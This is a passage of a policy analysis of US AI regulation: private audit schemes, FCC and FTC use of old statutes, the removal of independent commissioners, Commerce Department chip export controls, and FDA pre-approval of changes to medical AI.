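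Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, accept one argument for private standards, that legislatures and regulators struggle to turn legal aims into technical requirements quickly. But they see a "democratic deficit" when industry writes the standards, because many of the choices are about values. They propose that the government set the goals and require companies to buy oversight from private regulators it licenses. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such regulators would oversee. Fathom also concedes, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, that private governance "falls short on its own."

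### Objections and replies

Critics say developers are grading themselves, since each company chooses its own tests and limits. Defenders can reply that publication lets outsiders compare companies, and that Illinois auditors will catch broken promises. Both points are fair, but neither helps when a company makes a weak promise and keeps it. Legislators could fix this by letting the auditor judge whether the framework is adequate, but someone would then have to write standards for adequacy.

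The auditor's independence is also in doubt. Illinois forbids auditors and developers to hold financial interests in each other, and both states forbid fees that depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose another next year. Suppose an audit firm has eight developers as clients, each paying the same fee. A harsh report could cost it an eighth of its income, and the other seven clients would notice. California also relaxed one safeguard while drafting AB 1405: an early version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit, but the final version bars this only during the audit.

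*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a stronger remedy in which federal officials would accredit and supervise the auditors and eventually assign one to each area of risk. But officials need technical knowledge of their own to make good assignments, and an emergency management agency may not have it. Illinois could take the smaller step of making developers change auditors every few years.

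California's working groups are particularly vulnerable to capture, in which an industry gains control of its own regulation. The engineers from AI companies know the most about the technology and have the most to gain from easy criteria. Competing companies may expose each other's weak arguments, but they all benefit from cheap audits. Requiring the groups to include safety experts and leaving the final decision to the agency both limit this danger.

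These schemes start slowly, even though private standards are supposed to be fast. Illinois audits begin in 2028, about 18 months after Pritzker signed the act, and California's registry opens almost 28 months after Newsom signed AB 1405. The delay gives auditors time to hire and train staff, and companies can commission audits sooner. A more serious risk is that legislators will use voluntary audits as an excuse to postpone mandatory ones. SB 813 requires the agency to report the working groups' findings to the legislature, which could use them to write a mandatory standard, but the bill sets no deadline for the report.

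## The FCC and FTC: using old statutes on AI

Congress has not passed a general AI safety law like those in California, New York and Illinois, so a federal agency that wants to act on AI usually has to rely on an older statute. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcast networks, has applied a 1991 law on automated calls to AI voices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, relies on a 1938 ban on deceptive business practices. Using these statutes lets the agencies act without waiting for Congress, but judges now decide for themselves what those statutes mean. The FCC had already learned the risk of this in its long fight over broadband.

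### Four answers to one question

*Net neutrality* is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, without blocking or slowing some sites or selling priority to others. Whether the FCC can require it depends on two definitions that Congress wrote in 1996. A "telecommunications service" carries what its users send without changing it, and the FCC can impose strict duties on companies that sell one. An "information service" offers users the ability to generate, store, process or retrieve information, and the FCC has little direct power over it. Broadband has features of both, since it carries data and includes functions such as looking up web addresses.

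The FCC issued voluntary net neutrality guidelines in 2005 and tried to enforce them against a provider in 2008, according to Mondaq's *Why the FCC's Net Neutrality Rules Were Struck Down*. An appeals court blocked the enforcement, and the dispute shifted to how broadband should be classified.

| FCC decision | Broadband is | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 (cable internet) | An information service | Supreme Court upheld it in 2005 |
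| 2015 | A telecommunications service | Appeals court upheld it in 2016 |
| 2018 | An information service | Appeals court upheld most of it in 2019 |
| 2024 | A telecommunications service | Appeals court set it aside in 2025 |

Congress left the definitions unchanged during these years, but the FCC revised its reading of them after the White House changed hands, and the courts accepted each reading under *Chevron* deference (Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality*).

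The 2024 order reached the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, after *Loper Bright* ended that deference. On January 2, 2025, three judges held that broadband providers offer only an information service. "Applying Loper Bright means we can end the FCC's vacillations," they wrote, as quoted in Mondaq's *Sixth Circuit Blocks Net Neutrality* (2025). The FCC will therefore have no general direct role in regulating broadband unless Congress acts, according to Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025). If a later commission tried again, another appeals court could disagree with the Sixth Circuit, but it would also look for the statute's one best meaning, so the FCC can no longer expect courts to accept first one reading and then the other.

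The decision gave companies stability but made regulation less adaptable. It also left the states free to act. California's 2018 net neutrality law still applies (Cambridge, *Loper Bright Delivers Another Death Blow to Net Neutrality*).

### AI voices under a 1991 law

The FCC has had a stronger legal basis for acting on robocalls. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters got a call that imitated President Biden's voice and suggested they skip the state's primary. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 already banned most calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the recipient had agreed to them, but Congress had not defined "artificial."

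The commission had opened an inquiry into AI calls on November 16, 2023. On February 8, 2024, it released *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), a unanimous ruling that the ban covers AI-generated voices. It reasoned that these voices are artificial because no person is speaking. It also refused to exempt AI systems that supposedly do the job of a live agent. The ruling took effect the same day, and state attorneys general could use it against callers.

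The process took twelve weeks, less than a third of Bednar's average for a federal rule. The FCC could move this fast because it issued a *declaratory ruling*, which explains what existing law means, instead of writing a new rule.

The reading was only a modest stretch. Congress had chosen a general word, a federal appeals court had described artificial voices in much the same way a year earlier, and no commenter opposed the FCC's conclusion. Other cases are harder. Some call centers use software that changes a worker's accent while she talks. A person is speaking, so the FCC's main reason does not apply, but the sound that reaches the customer comes from a machine. For home lines, the 1991 law covers an artificial voice used "to deliver a message," so a company could argue that an AI agent answering questions is holding a conversation instead.

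### *McLaughlin*: trial judges may disagree with the FCC

Until 2025, companies had little chance to raise such arguments once a ruling was a few months old. The Hobbs Act gives federal appeals courts the exclusive power to "determine the validity" of most FCC orders, and challengers must file there within 60 days (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Leveling—or Blowing Up—the Hobbs Act Playing Field?* (2025)). Many trial judges concluded that they had to follow any order that had survived this period.

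The Supreme Court rejected that view in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson Corporation*. A chiropractic practice had sued McKesson, a health care company, over unsolicited advertising faxes. While the case was pending, the FCC announced that the 1991 law does not cover faxes that people receive through online services, and the lower courts treated that as binding. In June 2025 the justices held, six to three, that a trial judge in a civil enforcement case must decide what the statute means, giving the agency's view appropriate respect. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that it would be "impractical and unfair" to make everyone whom an order might affect sue within 60 days or lose the chance to challenge it (U.S. Supreme Court (2025)). Justice Kagan wrote in dissent that a trial judge cannot reject an order because the appeals courts have exclusive power to determine its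 validity.

Suppose a chain of dental clinics has an AI agent phone the cellphones of 2,000 former patients in 2027 without their consent. The law allows damages of $500 a call, so the patients could claim $1 million. The 60 days for challenging the FCC's ruling ended in April 2024, but the chain can still argue in court that "artificial" meant something narrower in 1991. The chain would probably lose, because the FCC's reading is the most natural one. The company with the accent software would have a better chance, and judges in different districts could disagree until the appeals courts settled the question.

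A court has already rejected one of the FCC's older readings. In 2012 the commission required written consent for automated marketing calls to cellphones, although the statute requires only "prior express consent." In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit held in *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control* that spoken consent is enough (Inside Global Tech, *Fifth Circuit Effectively Nullifies FCC Prior Express Written Consent Requirement*, 2026). The FCC's 2024 ruling on AI voices repeats the written-consent requirement for marketing calls, so that requirement now carries little weight in private suits in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Some trial judges have also rejected the FCC's long-held view that a text message is a "call," according to CompliancePoint's *5th Circuit Rules Written Consent Not Required for Prerecorded Calls*.

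### Loosening a rule is harder too

The FCC reading at issue in *McLaughlin* had favored business, though the case is often cast as a defeat for regulation. The FCC had narrowed the law, and McKesson lost the automatic protection this gave it. Callers would likewise have no automatic protection if today's FCC reversed its 2024 reading and announced that AI voices were not "artificial." People who received the calls could still sue, and a judge who thought the 2024 reading was correct would let them collect.

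An agency that wants to deregulate is safer using a power to make exceptions, if Congress gave it one. On August 31, 2026, the Club for Growth, a conservative political group, asked the FCC to let political callers use artificial voices, including AI voices, on cellphones without consent. The group called its request a waiver, but the FCC's staff noticed that it also sought an exemption from the 1991 statute (FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026)). An agency can waive its own rule but needs permission from Congress to set aside a statute. The 1991 statute lets the FCC exempt calls that cost the recipient nothing, on conditions that protect privacy.

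The group argues that unsolicited automated political calls to landlines are already legal and that AI would help campaigns reach voters in more languages. It would let people opt out and would limit callers to three calls in 30 days. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat on the commission, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation" (Swenson (2026), in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*). Voters might also not know that an AI agent was recording what they told it.

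The FCC does not appear to have granted the request before the November election or since. An exemption would be more durable than a new definition of "artificial" because it would rest on an express power. But in 2020 the Supreme Court struck down an exemption that Congress itself had written for calls collecting government debts, because it favored one subject of speech over others. An exemption for political calls alone would be open to the same constitutional objection.

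### How the FTC makes a rule

The FTC's basic power is broader than the FCC's. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in almost every industry, and those words can cover a fake AI lawyer as easily as a fake medicine. Turning them into a detailed rule takes unusually long, however. Since 1975, the FTC has had to follow a procedure with several steps that ordinary notice and comment lacks:

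1. It publishes an advance notice that describes the problem and asks for suggestions.
2. It publishes a proposal, with reason to believe that the practice is prevalent.
3. If the rule would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, it also publishes a preliminary analysis of costs, benefits and alternatives.
4. It offers an informal hearing, at which participants may be able to cross-examine witnesses on disputed facts.
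5. It publishes the final rule with a final analysis.

A mistake at any step can undo years of work. In October 2024, five years after publishing the advance notice, the FTC adopted a "click to cancel" rule that would have made canceling a subscription as easy as signing up. When it proposed the rule, the FTC estimated that the effect would be below $100 million a year, so it skipped the preliminary analysis. The hearing officer then found that the effect would be larger. The FTC published a final analysis but never did the preliminary one.

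In July 2025 the Eighth Circuit struck down the whole rule days before companies had to comply with its main requirements. The judges reasoned that businesses had lost the chance to comment on the analysis and on cheaper alternatives while the FTC could still change course. The court did not hold that the FTC lacked the power to write the rule, so the agency may try again if it completes the step it skipped. New York City has since adopted its own version, Techdirt reports.

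An FTC rule on AI hiring tools or chatbots would have to go through the same five steps. If that process took five years, a rule the FTC started in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, would be finished in late 2027. Congress can let the agency use ordinary notice and comment instead for a particular subject, as it did for children's online privacy.

### Rytr: a twenty-year order that lasted one

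The FTC has therefore mostly regulated AI by suing individual companies. In September 2024 it announced a group of cases over deceptive AI products, most of which concerned false claims about what a product could do. Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group, cites these cases as examples of the FTC's usual approach.

The FTC went further in its case against Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant that could produce detailed customer reviews from a few words of input. The FTC alleged that subscribers could use it to flood the internet with fake reviews. Rytr settled, and an order that became final in December 2024 barred it from selling any service for writing reviews. Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented, arguing that the tool had honest uses and that the agency had not shown that anyone had posted a fake review made with it.

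FTC orders usually last twenty years. In December 2025 the FTC, now chaired by Ferguson, set this one aside after a review that President Trump's AI plan had called for. The agency concluded that the complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened innovation. It needed no rulemaking to impose the order or to set it aside.

Rytr settled, so no judge decided whether selling such a tool is unfair or deceptive. According to TechFreedom's *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026), none of the FTC's consumer protection cases on AI appears to have produced a decision on the merits by a court or by the commission itself. TechFreedom, a think tank skeptical of regulation, concludes that the agency has no body of AI law to summarize and can only give its opinion of how general principles apply. A company that wants to know what the FTC Act requires of its AI model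 can read the settlements, but a new majority on the commission can abandon any of them.

### The order to override state laws

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which aims to replace differing state AI laws with a single national policy. Congress had declined to block those laws, so he assigned tasks to agencies, including the FTC and the FCC.

The FTC had 90 days to explain when its ban on deception *preempts*, or overrides, state laws that require AI models to alter their "truthful outputs." It published a draft on July 1, 2026, about sixteen weeks late, after a 2–0 vote. According to the FTC (2026), companies that distort an AI system's answers for undisclosed ideological reasons may be deceiving customers who expect accuracy. The FTC gave Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as an example of a state law that seems to force such distortion, and called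 it "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme." Colorado had replaced that act with a narrower one in May. Comments closed on July 31, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

The FCC has been told to consider a national standard for what AI developers must report and disclose, which would override conflicting state laws. Its deadline is 90 days after the Commerce Department publishes a review of state AI laws (Davis Wright Tremaine (2025)). Chairman Brendan Carr promised to open the proceeding and said, "We're open-minded on where that goes," according to FedScoop. As of early December 2026, there was no clear sign that it had opened.

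In September 2025, before the order, the FCC had already asked whether state AI laws were getting in the way of building networks, in an inquiry into obstacles to that work. Trade groups urged the FCC to override those laws. Twenty-three attorneys general replied that their laws, on matters such as AI-set rents and scams, were not "remotely related" to limiting telecommunications networks (Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down*).

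### Would the FTC's position hold up?

Applying the six questions that follow from the Supreme Court's recent decisions to the FTC's draft policy statement gives a fairly clear answer. The draft has no effective date, so nobody has missed a deadline to sue. Even the final statement may be hard to challenge. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* describes a policy statement as normally the least binding form of guidance, so a judge would probably consider the issue only if a company cited the statement in a lawsuit over a state law.

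The judge would then ask whether Congress had clearly given the FTC such a large power. The general ban on deception has coexisted with thousands of state consumer laws since 1938, and using it to cancel state AI laws would be new. *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited* (Jung, 2026) argues more broadly that the agency has only limited power to displace state law. If the FTC claimed only that one state requirement conflicted with Section 5, the major questions doctrine would matter less, and the case would depend on the ordinary meaning of "deceptive."

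The most serious difficulty for the FTC's theory is that a company could obey both federal and state law by disclosing what it does. Suppose a state required companies that sell résumé-scoring software to adjust the scores whenever the software rejected far more women than men. The FTC could argue that employers expect the raw score and that a hidden adjustment deceives them. But if the company stated in its contract that it adjusts scores to comply with state law, no employer would be deceived. BCLP notes that the draft stresses disclosure and does not prohibit the adjustment outright. A conflict would remain only if a state required the adjustment and also forbade companies to mention it.

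The answers to the next two questions, on delegation and its boundaries, do not help the FTC much. Congress has authorized it to define deceptive practices by rule, and such a rule can override a conflicting state law. But the FTC must follow the five steps to make one, and a statement issued without them does not have the force of a rule. On the last question, the FTC did take comments, which might make its reasoning more persuasive, but judges would still not have to follow it.

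Using the statement directly against AI companies also faces a constitutional objection. The First Amendment protects some uses of AI models as speech or editorial activity, as the ACLU (2026) told the FTC in its comment. A company sued over its chatbot's political slant would certainly make this argument, although the First Amendment does not protect lies about what a product does.

### Would the FCC's?

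The FCC has less statutory authority to draw on. Supporters of FCC preemption rely on Section 253 of the Communications Act, which lets the agency override state requirements that prohibit or effectively prohibit a company from providing a telecommunications service. A state law that barred phone companies from using AI to route calls might qualify, but a law that requires frontier model developers to publish safety frameworks does not prevent any company from providing phone service.

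The broadband decision further weakens the FCC's position. A chatbot offers the ability to generate information, so if the Communications Act covers it at all, it looks like an information service, a category over which the agency has little direct power. In 2019 an appeals court upheld most of the FCC's repeal of net neutrality but struck down its attempt to bar states from writing their own rules. The judges reasoned that an agency that had disclaimed the power to regulate broadband could not use that power to stop the states. If the FCC has no authority to impose reporting duties on AI developers, it would have the same trouble overriding New York's.

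The FCC would therefore probably lose on whether Congress clearly authorized it to act and, if it got past that, on the best reading of the statute. It could lose even if its procedure were flawless, because no provision delegates the subject to it. Advocacy groups including EPIC made essentially this argument in December 2025, when they told the FCC that Congress had given it no jurisdiction over state AI laws (EPIC (2026)).

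The administration's opponents once defended *Chevron* as a way for agencies to protect the public, while the administration's supporters celebrated its end. On state AI laws the positions have reversed, because the administration now needs judges to accept a generous reading of an old statute. In the meantime, the draft and the inquiry can still affect behavior. A state legislator may hesitate to sponsor a bill that the federal government has promised to attack, and a company may cite the FTC's draft when it asks an attorney general for leniency. Whether Washington should override state AI laws is still disputed, and a Utah legislator, an industry representative and a privacy advocate debated the question on a panel on December 2, 2026 (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

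### Commissioners the president can fire

Congress designed the FTC to resist sudden policy changes. Its five commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. Since 1914 the law had allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." The Supreme Court upheld that protection in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*.

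In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without citing any of the three grounds for removal. Slaughter's notice said her service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). She sued and won in the lower courts, but on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president may now remove the heads of many other independent agencies at will. The Court treated the Federal Reserve separately and did not let him fire one of its governors.

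The FCC's statute never contained such a protection. Many lawyers had assumed that its commissioners had one anyway, but the ruling leaves little basis for that assumption.

The effect on AI policy depends on the legal form the agency has used. A president who takes office in 2029 could, on his first day, fire every commissioner who disagreed with him. The FTC can act with a majority of its sitting members, so one or two friendly commissioners could withdraw the AI statement that week and begin reopening orders like Rytr's. The FCC needs three members to hold a vote. It had three in October 2026, so firing one would stop the full commission from acting until the Senate confirmed a replacement, though its staff could continue routine work.

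Binding rules are much better protected, because new commissioners can repeal one only through another rulemaking. The FTC's five steps apply to repeals too, so an AI rule would be slow to remove as well as slow to write. A rule that is still in court has less protection. In 2024 a federal judge in Texas struck down the FTC's ban on most noncompete agreements, which stop workers from joining a rival. In September 2025 the new commission dropped the appeal, without having to take comments or explain why the evidence for the ban was wrong.

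The president's power to remove commissioners at will could make agencies more adaptable, since the president can now order a change and commissioners cannot hold out for years. But the timing of changes will depend more on the president's priorities than on developments in the technology. Staggered terms also used to make it easier for agencies to stay consistent. Frequent reversals weaken an agency's claim to *Skidmore* respect, which depends partly on that consistency.

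## Export controls on AI chips: fast rules that do not last

The FTC lost its rule on canceling subscriptions because it skipped one preliminary analysis. Congress exempted the Commerce Department's export rules from nearly all the ordinary procedure, so the department can hardly lose a rule on AI chip exports that way. It has changed its chip rules every few months since 2022. The basic performance limit has lasted, but the department dropped its most ambitious rule two days before companies had to comply.

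### What the exemption removes

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods need a license to leave the country. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which directs the president to control exports for national security and foreign policy reasons and to keep a list of controlled items.

Under section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, functions under the act "shall not be subject to" most of the APA. The exemption has three main effects:

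- BIS need not publish a draft, take comments or wait 30 days before a rule takes effect.
- It need not hold formal hearings, except when it penalizes a company.
- Nobody can use the APA to ask a court to set a rule aside as arbitrary.

The APA already exempts foreign affairs functions from notice and comment, so the loss of court review is more unusual. Companies can still bring constitutional claims or argue that BIS plainly exceeded its powers, but the second argument rarely works. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged its place on a trade blacklist, and a federal appeals court held that it had to show that the department violated a clear and specific command in the statute. *Loper Bright* may not help such challengers much, since it relied on the APA's section on court review, which does not apply here.

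Congress kept some oversight. The president must tell one committee in each house about any proposed change to the export regulations and explain why, and the department must report to Congress every year. Neither requirement lets the committees block a rule.

### The 2022 limits and the chips built to pass them

In late August 2022 BIS notified Nvidia and AMD, which design most American AI chips, that some of their products now needed licenses for China, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer-Related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). BIS did not release a rule until October 7, and parts of it took effect that day, six days before it appeared in the *Federal Register*.

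The act has a separate procedure for emerging technologies that does include public comment. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) that it had not used this procedure for chipmaking equipment because the need was urgent. It invited comments after issuing the rule.

The rule restricted a chip if it reached two limits. The first was a *total processing performance* of 4,800, which is the number of trillions of operations the chip performs each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips.

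Nvidia's A100 performs 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its score was 624 × 8 = 4,992. Its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so the rule covered it. By early November Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but 400-gigabyte-a-second links. It later made a similar version of the much stronger H100 and called it the H800. Slower links make it harder to train a model on thousands of chips at once, but engineers can partly work around them. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

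### A new measure in 2023

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test, which Nvidia had designed the versions of its chips for China around, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Any data center chip that scored 4,800 or more now needed a license. So did a chip that scored 1,600 or more if its *performance density*, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, was at least 5.92. Lighter restrictions began at a score of 2,400.

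| Nvidia chip | Performance score | Link speed (GB per second) | Density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H20 (designed after the 2023 rule) | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Allowed | Allowed |

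Removing the link-speed test was enough to restrict the A800 and H800, because both chips already scored above 4,800. Officials said the density limit would capture them, according to Export Compliance Daily, but that limit was useful against a different workaround. Suppose Nvidia cut an A100 in half. Each half would score about 2,500, well under 4,800, and a buyer could order twice as many. But each half would still have a density of 6.0, so the new rule would restrict it.

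Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, used the same large piece of silicon as the H100 with most of its processing power disabled. That kept the density low and put the score 32 points below the lower tier. But the 2023 measure ignored memory speed, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's, which helps when a company runs a finished model for its users.

Nvidia took about a month to get around the first rule, and BIS took almost a year to respond, which is longer than Bednar's average for a federal rule with notice and comment. The exemption let BIS skip the comment period, but officials still had to study the new chips and draft a rule. They also learned from the comments they had invited in 2022. A BIS release, Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), lists public comments as one reason for dropping the link-speed test.

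### The diffusion rule

BIS published its most ambitious rule on January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office. The "AI diffusion" rule would have required licenses to export advanced chips worldwide, with broad exceptions for close allies and limits on how much computing power most other countries could buy. Companies would also have needed a license to export the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most powerful unpublished models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

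This rule did give companies time to prepare, since they did not have to comply with most of it until May 15. Chipmakers and foreign governments also used that time to object, and on May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

The announcement did not remove the diffusion rule from the regulations, however, and that rule had rewritten older text. Since 2023, companies had needed a license to sell advanced chips to a Chinese firm's subsidiary anywhere in the world. Exporters could no longer be sure that this requirement still applied, for example to a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia. BIS confirmed that it did on May 31, 2026, more than a year after the announcement, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). BIS did not formally repeal the diffusion rule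 until November 2026.

### From the H20 to the H200 and back

The administration also reversed itself on individual chips. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20 to China, and Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for chips and materials it could no longer sell there. Three months later the administration assured Nvidia that sales could resume (Becher 2025, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

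In January 2026 BIS went further. It had normally refused licenses to send China anything as strong as the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's performance score. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the new policy, under which BIS would consider each application separately. The conditions in the Federal Register text include a volume cap, so if Nvidia sold a million H200s for use in the United States, it could send at most 500,000 to China.

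BIS tightened policy again on November 19, 2026, by restricting remote access. Chinese companies had been renting time on advanced chips in other countries, which the rules on shipping chips did not clearly prevent. Exporters now need a license if they know that a data center will provide Chinese customers with computing power above a combined score of 12 million, or roughly 760 H200s. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

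The rule took effect on publication. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), comments are due by January 19, 2027. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license, so they must have one by mid-February, regardless of the comments.

### Congress turns to the defense bill

The latest tightening followed a national security scandal that led Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign. Congress had been working toward tighter controls for months. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three chip export bills to the defense authorization act (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*), which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On December 3 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the bills needed to be included,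 according to Faisal (2026), *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

The AI Overwatch Act would ban, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for exported chips, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines.

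As of December 4, Congress had not passed the package. If it does, officials could not end the Blackwell ban with an announcement, as the administration ended the diffusion rule. The 30-day window may be a weak check. Since the Supreme Court's 1983 decision on legislative vetoes, Congress can undo an agency's decision only by passing a measure and sending it to the president. A president whose own officials had approved the license would probably veto the measure.

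### Nine changes in four years

The table leaves out rules that cover all kinds of goods, as well as minor edits such as an April 2026 rule that only extended a deadline.

| Date | Change | Form | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | New performance measure | Rule | Still in use |
| December 2024 | Limits on fast memory and more chipmaking tools | Rule | Largely still in force |
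| January 2025 | Diffusion rule | Rule | Dropped after four months |
| January 2025 | Checks on chip factories' customers | Rule | Tightened in November 2026 |
| April 2025 | License required for the H20 | Notice to Nvidia | Reversed after three months |
| May 2025 | No enforcement of the diffusion rule | Announcement | Formal repeal 18 months later |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Assurance to Nvidia | Looser policy in January 2026 |
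| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Rule | In force, but Nvidia has stopped these sales |
| November 2026 | Limits on remote access | Rule | Open for comment |

From October 7, 2022, to November 19, 2026, these nine changes came an average of five and a half months apart. Six of them were published rules, which came about every eight months. Both intervals are shorter than the average time an ordinary federal agency takes to finish one rule. But four of the nine changes came within five months in early 2025, around a change of president. New technology explains the 2023 revision well, but most of the 2025 changes followed from politics.

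### What skipping the procedure cost

The ordinary procedure would have produced a public record. BIS published no rule when it stopped H20 sales in April 2025 or when it allowed them again in July, so nobody outside the government could compare its evidence for the two decisions. The November 2026 rule explained its purpose, but outsiders had to guess at the dispute behind it. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, called this unprecedented and took it as proof that Commerce had resisted the rule "to the bitter end" (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*).

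Companies also lost the advance warning that a draft rule gives. In 2022 they sent BIS more than 100 questions within a week of the rule's release, according to Kendler (2022), the official in charge of export licensing. If BIS had proposed the rule first, companies would have asked many of those questions before anyone had to comply. Disputes over what a rule means can also go unresolved for a long time. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about past remote access legally contestable, but a data center operator that disagrees with BIS may have to risk a penalty before it gets a hearing.

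The most serious drawback is that BIS's rules are easy to reverse. An ordinary agency must give good reasons for repealing a rule, and a court can reject them, as the Supreme Court did over airbags. The APA exemption that lets BIS tighten controls overnight also lets it loosen them overnight, so nobody could use the APA to make it justify dropping the diffusion rule or loosening its policy on the H200.

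Even so, the 4,800 limit has survived since 2022 with almost no protection from the courts, because presidents of both parties wanted some version of it. The government kept changing which countries and companies needed licenses, and whether China could buy particular chips, including the H20, which scores well below the limit.

### Does national security need this speed?

The strongest reason for the exemption is that a public proposal would defeat its own purpose. If BIS had published the 2022 limits as a draft and taken comments for 60 days, Chinese companies could have stockpiled A100s in the meantime. Officials also could not put some of the evidence for export controls in a public record because it is classified.

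These arguments justify tightening controls without notice, but they are much weaker for loosening them. A decision to let H200s into China does not depend on surprise. BIS could have published that policy as a draft and answered objections, and chipmakers would have lost only a few months of sales.

An agency that is exempt from procedural requirements may also be unwilling to act. According to TechSpot, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that his department and others had pressed for months for action on chip exports while Commerce stood in the way. BIS could legally have issued the remote-access rule at any time during those months.

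### Copying the exemption for domestic AI rules

Congress could write a similar exemption into a domestic AI law, because the APA is an ordinary statute that later laws can override. Congress has also done this for weapons. ATF's *Administrative procedures inapplicable* notes that functions under the main section of the Arms Export Control Act are exempt from the APA's rules on rulemaking and adjudication. Both exemptions concern foreign trade, where judges defer more to the president. A domestic AI agency whose rules no court could review for reasonableness would face a stronger constitutional challenge, especially if its rules limited AI models' output. Justice Kavanaugh's view that broad powers need firmer guidance from Congress would also support that challenge.

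The exemption would work badly even if courts accepted it. Suppose the imaginary licensing law for AI models, whose threshold the Commerce Department sets by rule, had the same exemption. The department could lower the threshold from 10<sup>26</sup> operations to 10<sup>25</sup> in a day instead of a year. The next administration could raise it to 10<sup>28</sup> just as fast, and the public could not challenge the administration's reasons in court. Developers would have little incentive to build expensive testing programs around a number that might not last.

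A narrower version would be safer. Congress could let an agency tighten a technical threshold immediately and take comments afterwards, but require ordinary notice and comment to loosen it, and keep court review for both. The agency could then act as fast as BIS did in October 2022, but could not reverse itself as freely as BIS did in 2025.

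## The FDA: approving future changes to medical AI in advance

The Commerce Department keeps its chip controls current by rewriting them, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves some changes to medical AI products before companies make them. That way, nobody has to file or review a new application for each of those changes. Congress gave the FDA this power in December 2022, after the agency had spent five years testing a more ambitious scheme that its older powers could not support.

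### Software that changes after approval

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if the maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) counts about 1,450 authorized devices that use AI, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. Most went through *510(k) clearance*, in which the FDA decides that a moderate-risk device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the *predicate*. New kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices go through *De Novo* classification, and high-risk devices need *premarket approval*, which requires clinical evidence.

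All three routes assess a product as it stands at the time of review. If the company later makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it normally has to apply again. That suits a hip implant, which stays the same for years. But a company could retrain its image-reading software several times a year. If each version needed an application, the company would probably save up its improvements while hospitals went on using the older version.

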